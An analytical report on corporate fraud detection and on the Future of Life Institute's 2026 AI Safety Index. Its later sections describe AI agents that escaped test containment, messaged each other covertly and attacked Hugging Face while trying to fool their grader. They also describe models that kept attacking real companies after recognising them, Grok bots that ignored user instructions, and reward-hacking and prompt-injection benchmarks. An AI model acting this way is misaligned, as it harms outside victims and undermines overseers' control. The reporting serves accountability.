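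Some commercial raters also sell scores based on accounts, including Audit Integrity, which did better than the other governance raters. *Detecting and Predicting Accounting Irregularities* (Price, Sharp and Wood, 2011) found that commercial risk measures beat academic ones in every head-to-head test of detecting misstatements. The commercial measures also did at least as well at predicting irregularities from figures reported a year before the misreporting began. So the problem with governance ratings can't simply be that companies sell them. A rater who examines the accounts for signs of manipulation has better evidence than one who counts independent directors. However, the academic models raise a hundred false alarms per hit, so the commercial measures could beat them and still raise many.

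Developers of newer models promise even earlier warnings. *Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) describes a model that signalled a significant risk at HP Inc. at the end of 2010, while the F-Score flagged the company's 2015 and 2016 accounts, the years of the misreporting. The model's developers chose this success themselves, as MSCI did with its downgrade of Equifax, so it means little without a count of the false alarms.

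Anyone with a company's annual report can calculate its forensic score, so executives can't suppress it, but they can work around it. Dechow and colleagues expected misstating companies to inflate sales on credit, but found that cash sales were rising too. Many of the companies had pushed goods onto customers at the end of a quarter or sold to related parties. A manager who knows that unpaid customer bills look suspicious can use one of these methods instead. The scores also require published accounts, which many private companies don't provide.

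### People who profit from bad news

Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price, have a reason to look for fraud but also a reason to hide their role in exposing it. Newspapers and court records identified them as the source in only five of the 216 cases. Dyck and colleagues therefore checked how many of each company's shares were on loan to short sellers in the three months before the fraud came out. If the number was more than three standard deviations above the previous year's level, they credited short sellers with the discovery, which raised the count to 22.

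This rule is generous, since a jump in short selling may mean only that traders had heard what an employee or journalist was about to reveal. As a warning signal, it would also have missed most frauds, because at most 22 of the 216 companies had such a jump (a sensitivity of about 10%). The study gives no figure for how often these jumps happen at honest companies.

Short selling gives an earlier signal. Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou studied companies that faced SEC enforcement and found that abnormal short selling rose steadily over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, especially when the misconduct was severe. But investors also short shares they simply consider overpriced, or to hedge other positions, so heavy short selling doesn't necessarily indicate fraud.

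Short sellers can spread false rumours about a sound company, and companies use that possibility to discredit accurate criticism. When Bethany McLean was preparing her 2001 article on Enron for *Fortune*, three Enron executives flew to New York to persuade her editors that she was wrong. Kenneth Lay complained to the managing editor that the magazine was relying on a source who would profit if the share price fell. The source may have had that motive but was right about Enron. Short sellers also risk lawsuits and losing access to the company, so some will trade on what they find without telling anyone.

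Credit rating agencies that charge investors have a milder version of the same incentive, because their subscribers want to hear about trouble early. Commentators often credit Egan-Jones, a small agency of this kind, with downgrading Enron and WorldCom before the larger agencies did. Judging that record would require knowing how many of the companies it downgraded early later recovered. A rater that acts faster will usually change its ratings more often, as Cantor and Mann's comparison showed.

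Investor-paid agencies may also have less information, since evidence from the 1970s suggests that issuers tell more to the agencies they pay. A company that dislikes an investor-paid rating can stop answering the agency's questions. Subscribers who already own the bonds may pressure the agency too.

### Inside knowledge or a reason to use it

Employees know what happens inside a company, while short sellers can profit from exposing misconduct. Dyck and colleagues tried to measure how much each advantage matters. In their statistical model, a potential detector with a financial reward was 23 percentage points more likely to expose a given fraud, and one without inside access was 15 points less likely. Career incentives added 11.5 points. When the researchers gave larger frauds more weight, the effect of access was no longer statistically significant.

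These figures are less reliable than they look. The model compares only ten types of detector, which differ in many ways besides inside access. The researchers also decided which types had that access after seeing where the whistleblowers had got their information.

Health care provides a better test of whether rewards lead employees to report fraud. Employees in every industry can see wrongdoing, but those who report fraud against the US government can claim 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, and the government pays for much of American health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care (about 7 of 17 cases) and 14% in other industries (about 19 of 135). The rewards did not seem to encourage baseless accusations, because a smaller share of lawsuits was frivolous in health care than in other industries.

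The difference remained after adjustments for regulation and the number of management layers in companies. Some of it could still come from access to information, because health care fraud may be easier for staff to see. Many employees handle false bills, while a few executives can hide a partnership.

People with inside access to a company often stay silent about fraud when they have no reward for reporting it. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and were publicly named, 82% said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. Auditors also see a company's records, but half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors when another outsider exposed it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, gave employees more protection against dismissal, but the share of externally detected frauds that employees exposed still fell from 18% to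 13%. Over the same period, the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, after reforms that increased their responsibilities and had independent directors, instead of managers, appoint them.

Access and incentives probably work best together, and most rankings rely on people with little of either. ESG raters who use only public documents lack access. *Fortune*'s respondents may hear about problems in their industry, but they gain nothing by reporting them in a survey about reputation. Outsiders can find some fraud without inside access if they look for it, as forensic scores and short sellers show. Dyck and colleagues proposed extending rewards to employees who expose any corporate fraud, and in 2010 Congress created a reward programme for securities fraud. If rewards explain the health care result, employees' share of detected frauds should have risen in other industries since then.

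## How AI developers' safety ratings are made

Organisations that rate AI developers have little more access than ESG raters do. They work mainly from what the companies publish and have no authority to enter a company or repeat its tests. The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its Summer 2026 edition, published in July, is the fourth since November 2024 and the latest listed on the institute's home page.

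### From evidence to grades

The institute's staff chose nine companies that build highly capable AI models. Five are US-owned (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and one is French (Mistral). For each company, staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it came from public sources such as news articles, test results and system cards (the reports that developers issue with new models). Staff also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, which only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

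Seven researchers and governance experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains into an overall score on the US scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and F is 0.

| | Overall score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
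|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
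| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Existential Safety covers planning for future systems that match or exceed human abilities and might escape control.

The grading scale is unclear about how to grade a company that tests its model thoroughly and finds it dangerous. In Risk Assessment, an A requires both state-of-the-art testing and "no serious harm potential", while an F means no credible testing and uncontrolled harm, so this company fits neither description. Reviewers have to decide whether the testing or the danger matters more, and they may decide differently.

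The letters are also coarser than the scores. Converting the six letters back into numbers and averaging them gives less than the published score for every company (2.10 for OpenAI, for example, instead of 2.28), so the institute seems to round letters down. This makes OpenAI's apparent downgrade since the previous edition, from C+ to C, almost meaningless. Its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, and the line for a C+ is 2.3. (The institute's own text still calls it a C+ in one place.)

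### What has changed since winter

The table adds scores from the two earlier editions, including the winter Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change since winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
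| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | – |

The top three companies have kept the same order throughout, but the lower scores have been much less steady. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then lost most of the gain. Its conduct may have changed that much, but the panel changed too. It had six members in summer 2025, eight that winter and seven in 2026, when two left and one joined. The institute also added two indicators to Current Harms in 2026, on safety incidents and military use. Changes of half a point near the bottom of the table may therefore reflect changes in the grading more than changes at the company.

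Some changes in the domain grades are hard to reconcile with the reviewers' comments. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers considered its framework the most detailed of the nine, with clear definitions and outside reviews of its risk reports, and apparently gave that more weight than the weakened promise. That judgement is defensible, but someone who saw only the grade would conclude that Anthropic had strengthened its commitments.

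### What the indicators record

The table sorts the Index's indicators by the kind of evidence they use, to show how much the Index could reward disclosure instead of conduct. The first column counts indicators based on what a company publishes, states or signs, such as its own test results, policies and voluntary codes. The second counts those based on tests that outsiders run on the company's models. The third counts those that mainly concern what the company has done, such as how it has treated whistleblowers.

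| Domain | Published, stated or signed | Measured by outsiders | Known conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Governance | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Information Sharing | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 4 | 5 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Watermarking, for example, is in the first column because companies describe their own watermarks, although outsiders can test some of them. About three-quarters of the indicators depend on what companies choose to reveal, and moving a few would not change that share much. The four outside measurements are all benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in the Current Harms domain. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, these four would determine only about 7% of the overall score.

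The first column does contain real evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the model the reviewers considered, describes tests in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get dangerous help from it. A company that publishes such tests has probably done more safety testing than a company that publishes nothing.

The top three companies all get their best grades in Information Sharing, the domain where disclosure matters most. Leaving it out lowers their overall scores a little. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is the average of six domains, so its domain scores add up to about 15.96. Its B+ in Information Sharing, which was rounded down, represents a score between 3.3 and 3.7. Subtracting that and dividing by five gives about 2.5. By the same method, OpenAI drops to about 2.2 and Google DeepMind to about 1.8. The order and the gaps stay roughly the same,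 so the companies' lead doesn't depend on this one domain.

This offers limited reassurance, because the other domains also rely on documents. The best available check is the Current Harms domain, where the top three companies still lead. The order below them changes, with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each getting a C- and Meta a D-, even though Meta ranks above both overall.

The grades in the other five domains are closely correlated with each other, at 0.85 to 0.97 when calculated from the published letters. Their correlations with Current Harms are lower, at 0.60 to 0.79. These figures are rough because they cover only nine companies. A company with a large safety team may really do well at testing, governance and research. But reviewers know which company they are grading, so the pattern could also be a halo effect, in which their overall impression of a company influences each grade. Either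 way, the six domains provide far fewer than six independent pieces of evidence about a company.

### What the institute cannot check

The Index's biggest limit is that the Future of Life Institute cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The Institute calls this a significant limitation "given the high stakes involved". It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that publishes little. DeepSeek's F for Risk Assessment, for example, could mean that the company does hardly any testing or that it doesn't publish the results. The Index also leaves out some important practices, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely discuss them.

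One of the Index's indicators is whether outside experts check a developer's own safety evaluations, as the back-checks in Gujarat did for pollution readings. The evidence sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. This may change because an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

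Outsiders test some models before release, but under terms the developer sets. OpenAI told the institute that it offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release findings, and OpenAI has the final say on what appears in its system card. OpenAI also said that its own staff had begun to use GPT-5.5 widely before outsiders finished testing it. Google DeepMind also pays its outside testers and publishes its own summary of their findings. These arrangements resemble issuer-pays ratings, except that the public may see only the developer's version of the findings.

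The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank about companies that fund research in their field, but it prevents anyone else from measuring how much the reviewers agree. They sometimes disagree. In Governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

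Suppose five reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for the same company have a standard deviation of one full letter. If their errors are independent, the standard error is about 0.18 for each overall score and about 0.26 for the difference between two companies. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind could then easily be due to chance, but Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta is probably too large to be chance. If reviewers agree more closely than this, the smaller gaps are stronger evidence of real differences. The institute could show how closely they agree by publishing the individual grades without the reviewers' names.

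### Criticisms of the Index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says openly in its two-page summary that it wants the Index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

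This probably affects how harsh the grades are more than the order of the companies. A panel that worries about losing control of AI will give low marks for Existential Safety, where no company got more than a D+. Readers who consider that risk remote can ignore the domain, and the top four companies stay in the same order without it. There is also no obvious favouritism towards the institute's friends. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) notes that Musk supported the institute early on, and his company xAI now has a failing grade. A campaigning rater can still choose indicators that suit its cause, and two of the institute's deserve a closer look.

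One of the two rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey. The other rewards support for an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The statement called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public supports it. Declining to sign may reflect disagreement with the ban rather than carelessness about safety. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did.

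These indicators have little direct effect on a company's overall score. They are two of the ten in Information Sharing, so if reviewers weighted all ten equally, going from an F to an A on both would raise the overall score by only 0.13. In practice, reviewers seem to have given them little weight. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, yet it got a D in this domain, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither. Still, an extra 0.13 would put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which leads it by only 0.01.

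Answering the survey probably helps more in other domains, because it gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing, and Google DeepMind and Meta used their answers to describe policies they had not published. Between winter and summer, Meta began answering the survey and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. The survey can't be the whole explanation, because Meta had also published a fuller safety framework and run more tests, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of children. DeepSeek's score fell even further than xAI's, although it had answered neither survey.

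The Future of Life Institute also publishes advice for each company on how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". In winter its advice to Meta included completing the survey. Publishing the advice is fair to the companies and may improve their conduct, since some of it, such as protecting whistleblowers, is worth following for its own sake. But companies can also use it to find the improvements that take the least effort. Meta's grades rose in the four domains that deal with testing, frameworks, governance and disclosure, and fell from D+ to D- in Current Harms. Gaming would produce roughly this pattern, although the new indicators in Current Harms could account for the fall.

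Mistral objects that the method doesn't suit a company that releases *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and run. It argued in a statement to Axios that its business customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that a few companies should not decide in private what is safe for everyone else. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a reply.

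Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a developer prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard to do once users have their own copy. A low mark for this is unfair if the Index is meant to measure how careful Mistral is, but reasonable if it is meant to measure risk, because a criminal who downloads a model will not add the safety controls that a bank would. Most of the other indicators apply to open and closed models alike. A company that releases open weights can still publish a whistleblower policy or test for dangerous capabilities before release, and Mistral got an F in five of the six domains. Z.ai, which also releases open models, answered the survey.

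The Chinese companies could make a similar complaint. Many of the indicators reward voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, while Chinese developers deal mainly with binding rules and government standards. One indicator is whether a company has reported to a scheme set up by the G7, which doesn't include China. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to offset this, but lets them decide how much to allow for the difference.

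### Other ratings of AI developers

SaferAI, a non-profit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks, and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It assesses how well each framework identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds, what the company will do when a model crosses one, and who inside the company is responsible. The ratings are useful for comparing companies' promises, but a company can write an excellent framework and fail to follow it.

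AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, has a broader scope. It assesses what leading companies do to prevent catastrophic risks from AI, including the safety research they publish. Stein-Perlman also runs AISafetyClaims.org, which examines the companies' arguments that their models are safe. He last updated both sites in September 2025, before the companies released any of the models the Summer 2026 Index considers.

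Agreement between these ratings and the Index is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would be, because they share sources. The institute took its four Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence for them, and used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research as the starting point for its own. The Index's reviewers do their own grading, but the ratings will still tend to share mistakes. If the errors in two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the two together provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ratings.

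The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University first published in October 2023 and updated in May 2024, scores how much developers disclose about their models. Disclosure bias isn't a flaw in the index, since it claims to measure only transparency. But a company could score highly by fully describing poor practices, so a high score is not a safety rating.

A newer project tests the models directly. The start-up Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks on models from many developers, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another measures *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

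| Model (developer) | Test | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Reward hacking | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Reward hacking | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Reward hacking | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | Reward hacking | 62.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | 94.3% |

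These results partly support the Index. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places on the reward hacking test. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, which weakens Mistral's defence. But a single grade for a whole company hides differences between its models. One Google DeepMind model did worse than xAI's on the first test, and another did best of all on the second.

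Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has business ties to the industry. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nvidia's poor result suggests that working with Gray Swan doesn't earn a company a good score. The tracker covers only how a model behaves in a test, so it can't show whether a developer ignores its staff's warnings or gives its own unreleased models too much freedom. Outsiders still have to rely on documents, leaks and incidents to learn about those problems.

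## What the 2026 incidents show about AI safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute published its Summer 2026 Index on 7 July, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Within eleven weeks, the four companies with the highest grades had all admitted that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of the break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can hack by having it attack an imaginary target. Several happened before 3 June but were not yet public then, so they test whether the Index can detect hidden unsafe practice.

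### What the companies disclosed

| Company | What happened | Date in 2026 | Made public | Before the 3 June cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | September | Yes |
| Anthropic | Three Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 30 July | At least the earliest |
| OpenAI | Agents used other people's login credentials on Hugging Face | May | August | Yes |
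| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | 18 September | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 entered a company's systems and changed them | By late July | 5 August | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | No |

OpenAI's case was the largest. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but by 26 May some had found a way out and were leaving each other messages in shared software. An internal team noticed some of this around then, a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, the day the Index came out.

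Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible. The agents had also got into an account belonging to a Modal Labs customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

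OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

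OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had found three break-ins by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the test machines online. The test environments came from Irregular, an Israeli start-up that many developers hire to test their models. Two of the three victims did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

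The search missed the January incident. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, then scanned about 481 million more transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had said that the models believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it withdrew part of that explanation and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and that some had been reckless.

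Meta and Google said nothing publicly until journalists found out. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported Meta's case from unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) carried the company's confirmation. Google learned of its model's three break-ins from Irregular in late July and confirmed them in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports Google's view that it did not have to tell the public because the model had done no damage. Google did make sure the three companies knew.

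Running a hacking test on a machine with an open internet connection is unsafe, and OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. "Misconduct" may still sound harsh, because none of the developers seems to have wanted these incidents. The Index's reviewers could not have known about any of this, and in the spring most of the people running these companies didn't know either.

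### One chance in 126

If break-ins had struck four of the nine rated companies at random, the chance of their being the top four would have been 1 in 126, since there are 126 ways to choose four companies from nine. Taken at face value, this suggests that a high grade is a warning sign. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made this point as a joke when Google confirmed its case, writing that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench".

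The figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because it depends on the edition of the Index. Meta ranked sixth of eight in the winter edition, before it began answering the institute's survey. In that edition, four companies picked at random from the eight would have ranked at least as highly as the actual four, by the sum of their ranks, about 6% of the time.

The four companies' cases are also not four separate pieces of evidence. Anthropic, Google and Meta had all hired Irregular. A spokesperson for the firm said that Google's problem was the same one that had affected other developers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). One contractor's mistake therefore accounts for three of the four companies. (Some press reports connect Irregular with the Hugging Face attack too, but OpenAI's technical report describes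 tests in OpenAI's own research environment.)

Companies that run more tests have more chances for one to go wrong. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and one with 100,000 runs would have about an 88% chance. In practice, incidents would tend to cluster, because one faulty setup can affect many runs. A developer that never tests whether its models can hack will never have this kind of accident, and several low-ranked companies showed reviewers little sign of testing.

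Greater model capability also helps explain the incidents, though more in some cases than in others. OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws, which a weaker model probably couldn't have done. Anthropic's models mostly relied on basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Gemini guessed a password. Weaker models could have done some of that with the same open connection.

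Finally, a break-in becomes public only if somebody looks for it and then admits to it. Anthropic found its first three cases within two days of starting to search, and it might not have searched if OpenAI hadn't announced its own. If a developer at the bottom of the table had had the same accident in April, there is a good chance nobody would know about it.

A rough calculation shows how much of the pattern testing and disclosure could explain. Suppose all nine companies are equally careful, but the chance of a publicly known break-in is 80% at a company that tests heavily and investigates afterwards, and 10% at one that does little of either. If the top four are the heavy testers, exactly those four would have known cases about 24% of the time. If every company instead had the same chance of a known case, the pattern would appear at most 0.2% of the time. The percentages are invented, but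 the top four do appear to test more, so the 1 in 126 figure is very weak evidence on whether their grades are reversed.

To compare the nine companies fairly, the same investigator would have to search all their records in the same way and calculate the number of incidents per test run at each. Studies of corporate fraud also suffer from unequal scrutiny. The collapse of Arthur Andersen partly solved that problem for them, but nothing similar has happened to AI developers.

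Irregular's mistake accidentally tested several models by giving them much the same opportunity to do harm. By Google's account, Gemini stopped in all three cases when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. This is only weak evidence in favour of Google, the lower-ranked company, because single runs are a poor guide. Another Anthropic model also stopped by itself, but when Anthropic re-ran the test from various points in the transcript, that model usually continued its attack. Gemini might also continue if its tests were re-run.

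### The companies with lower grades

No similar break-in had come to light at xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral by November 2026. The nearest case at Alibaba was reported before the Index came out, in a paper by a team there on its ROME model. An agent in training had opened a connection to an outside computer without being told to, and had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The agent misused Alibaba's own machines and is not known to have entered anyone else's, so it falls just outside the table's definition. A slightly looser definition would include it and remove the perfect split between the top four and the rest.

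At xAI, outsiders found several failures of a different kind:

- In July, a researcher using the name Cereblab found that xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, was copying users' entire code repositories to the company's servers without telling them. The Russian article *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026) reports that switching off the setting for sharing data did not stop the copying. Elon Musk promised to delete the files.
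- Two Grok Bot assistants made 31 unapproved attempts in five days to get at a security company's emails, calendars and other data, according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. One employee had told the bot four times in an afternoon not to set up recurring tasks. The company's own gateway blocked every attempt. xAI said that the requests came from a background feature, which it left on by default.
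- Apps that people had built with Grok Build could be found by strangers, which exposed internal material from a hospital group, a fire department and xAI itself, as Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reports.

These incidents are modest evidence in the Index's favour. The institute had given xAI an F for Current Harms, the domain that includes user privacy, and more privacy failures then came out. But Grok has many users and a famous owner, so security researchers have good reason to examine it. A similar fault in a less popular tool could easily go unreported.

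In the better-known case, at the end of December 2025 and in early January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. The winter Index, published in December a few weeks before the images appeared, had already given xAI a D overall.

That doesn't show that the grade predicted the scandal, since Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all scored lower than xAI in that edition and none of them had a scandal like this. Public information about the product was probably a better warning, because xAI had already released a "spicy" mode for making sexual content in the summer of 2025. The harsher grades in July 2026 came after the scandal and partly reflect the harm.

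### What a high grade can vouch for

A high grade is good evidence that a company has written policies, since a company could hardly fake the existence of a public document. Reviewers can read its safety framework and compare it with others, and anyone who doubts the reviewers can read it too.

A high rating in the Index is fairly good evidence that a company tests its models. The incidents support the Index on this point, because they show that its top four companies were running demanding cyber tests, some with outside contractors. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI ranked first in Risk Assessment because it had the broadest range of tests.

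But the Index's six indicators for Risk Assessment cover which tests a developer runs and who helps with them. None deals directly with whether the developer can keep the model contained during a test. Companies get credit on one indicator for "elicitation", which means drawing out everything a model can do. Developers often remove a model's safeguards to do this, as they did in these tests. That is sensible in a sealed environment, since the aim is to find out how dangerous the model could be. It also means, though, that a company could improve its grade with a practice that makes a containment failure more serious.

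A high grade is least informative about whether anything remains hidden. The incidents had stayed hidden for different reasons, most of which did not involve lying. When Anthropic published its system card for Opus 4.7, which the Index's reviewers read, it didn't know that the model had attacked a real company. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so even a completely candid company would have given reviewers a false impression.

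At OpenAI, some staff knew part of what had happened in May, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. A survey sent to the company's policy team would probably not have uncovered the problem. Google's leaders knew about their company's incidents from late July but didn't disclose them for about seven weeks. The institute had already finished its grading, so this silence didn't mislead the reviewers, but it shows that even companies near the top of the table can decide not to publish a safety failure.

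The institute had warned about some of this, though people who look only at the letter grades will miss the warning. Its July report called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as companies whose public messages differed from what they did.

Reviewers for the next edition will have to decide how to grade the incidents. If they mark down the companies that disclosed them, developers will learn that searching their own records is bad for their grade. METR faced a similar problem when it wrote about OpenAI, and acknowledged that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. Reviewers could instead mark companies down for the unsafe setup and give them credit for reporting it quickly. Anthropic, which searched and then published within a week, would do better under that rule than Google. A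 company that claims to have found nothing should get credit only if it explains how it searched.

### What inspectors could find

Someone with access to a company's internal records can discover things that a reader of its published documents can't. For example, METR worked at Anthropic from August to October on a separate question, how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic's August risk report dealt partly with this. METR read both the public version and a private one, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A rater who relied on public disclosures would have given Anthropic credit for publishing the report and would have had no way to notice the understatement.

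METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can't check this estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and that, according to METR, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Both reasons may be genuine, but the public still has to rely on trust, now in METR rather than in Anthropic.

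METR's independence has limits too. It relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it accepts free use of their models, worth roughly $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. It also depends on companies inviting it to investigate. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and excluded the May warnings and its own response to the incident. METR says that nothing OpenAI removed from the report was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes in the report. The limited scope was the larger restriction, because the most important question in judging OpenAI is whether it should have acted sooner.

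The proposed inspection schemes differ in who controls them:

| Scheme | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | What the inspector examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews | The developer invites METR | METR's donors, with free model use from the developer | Internal records, within agreed limits |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer admits them voluntarily | Depends on the agreement | The developer's work from the inside |
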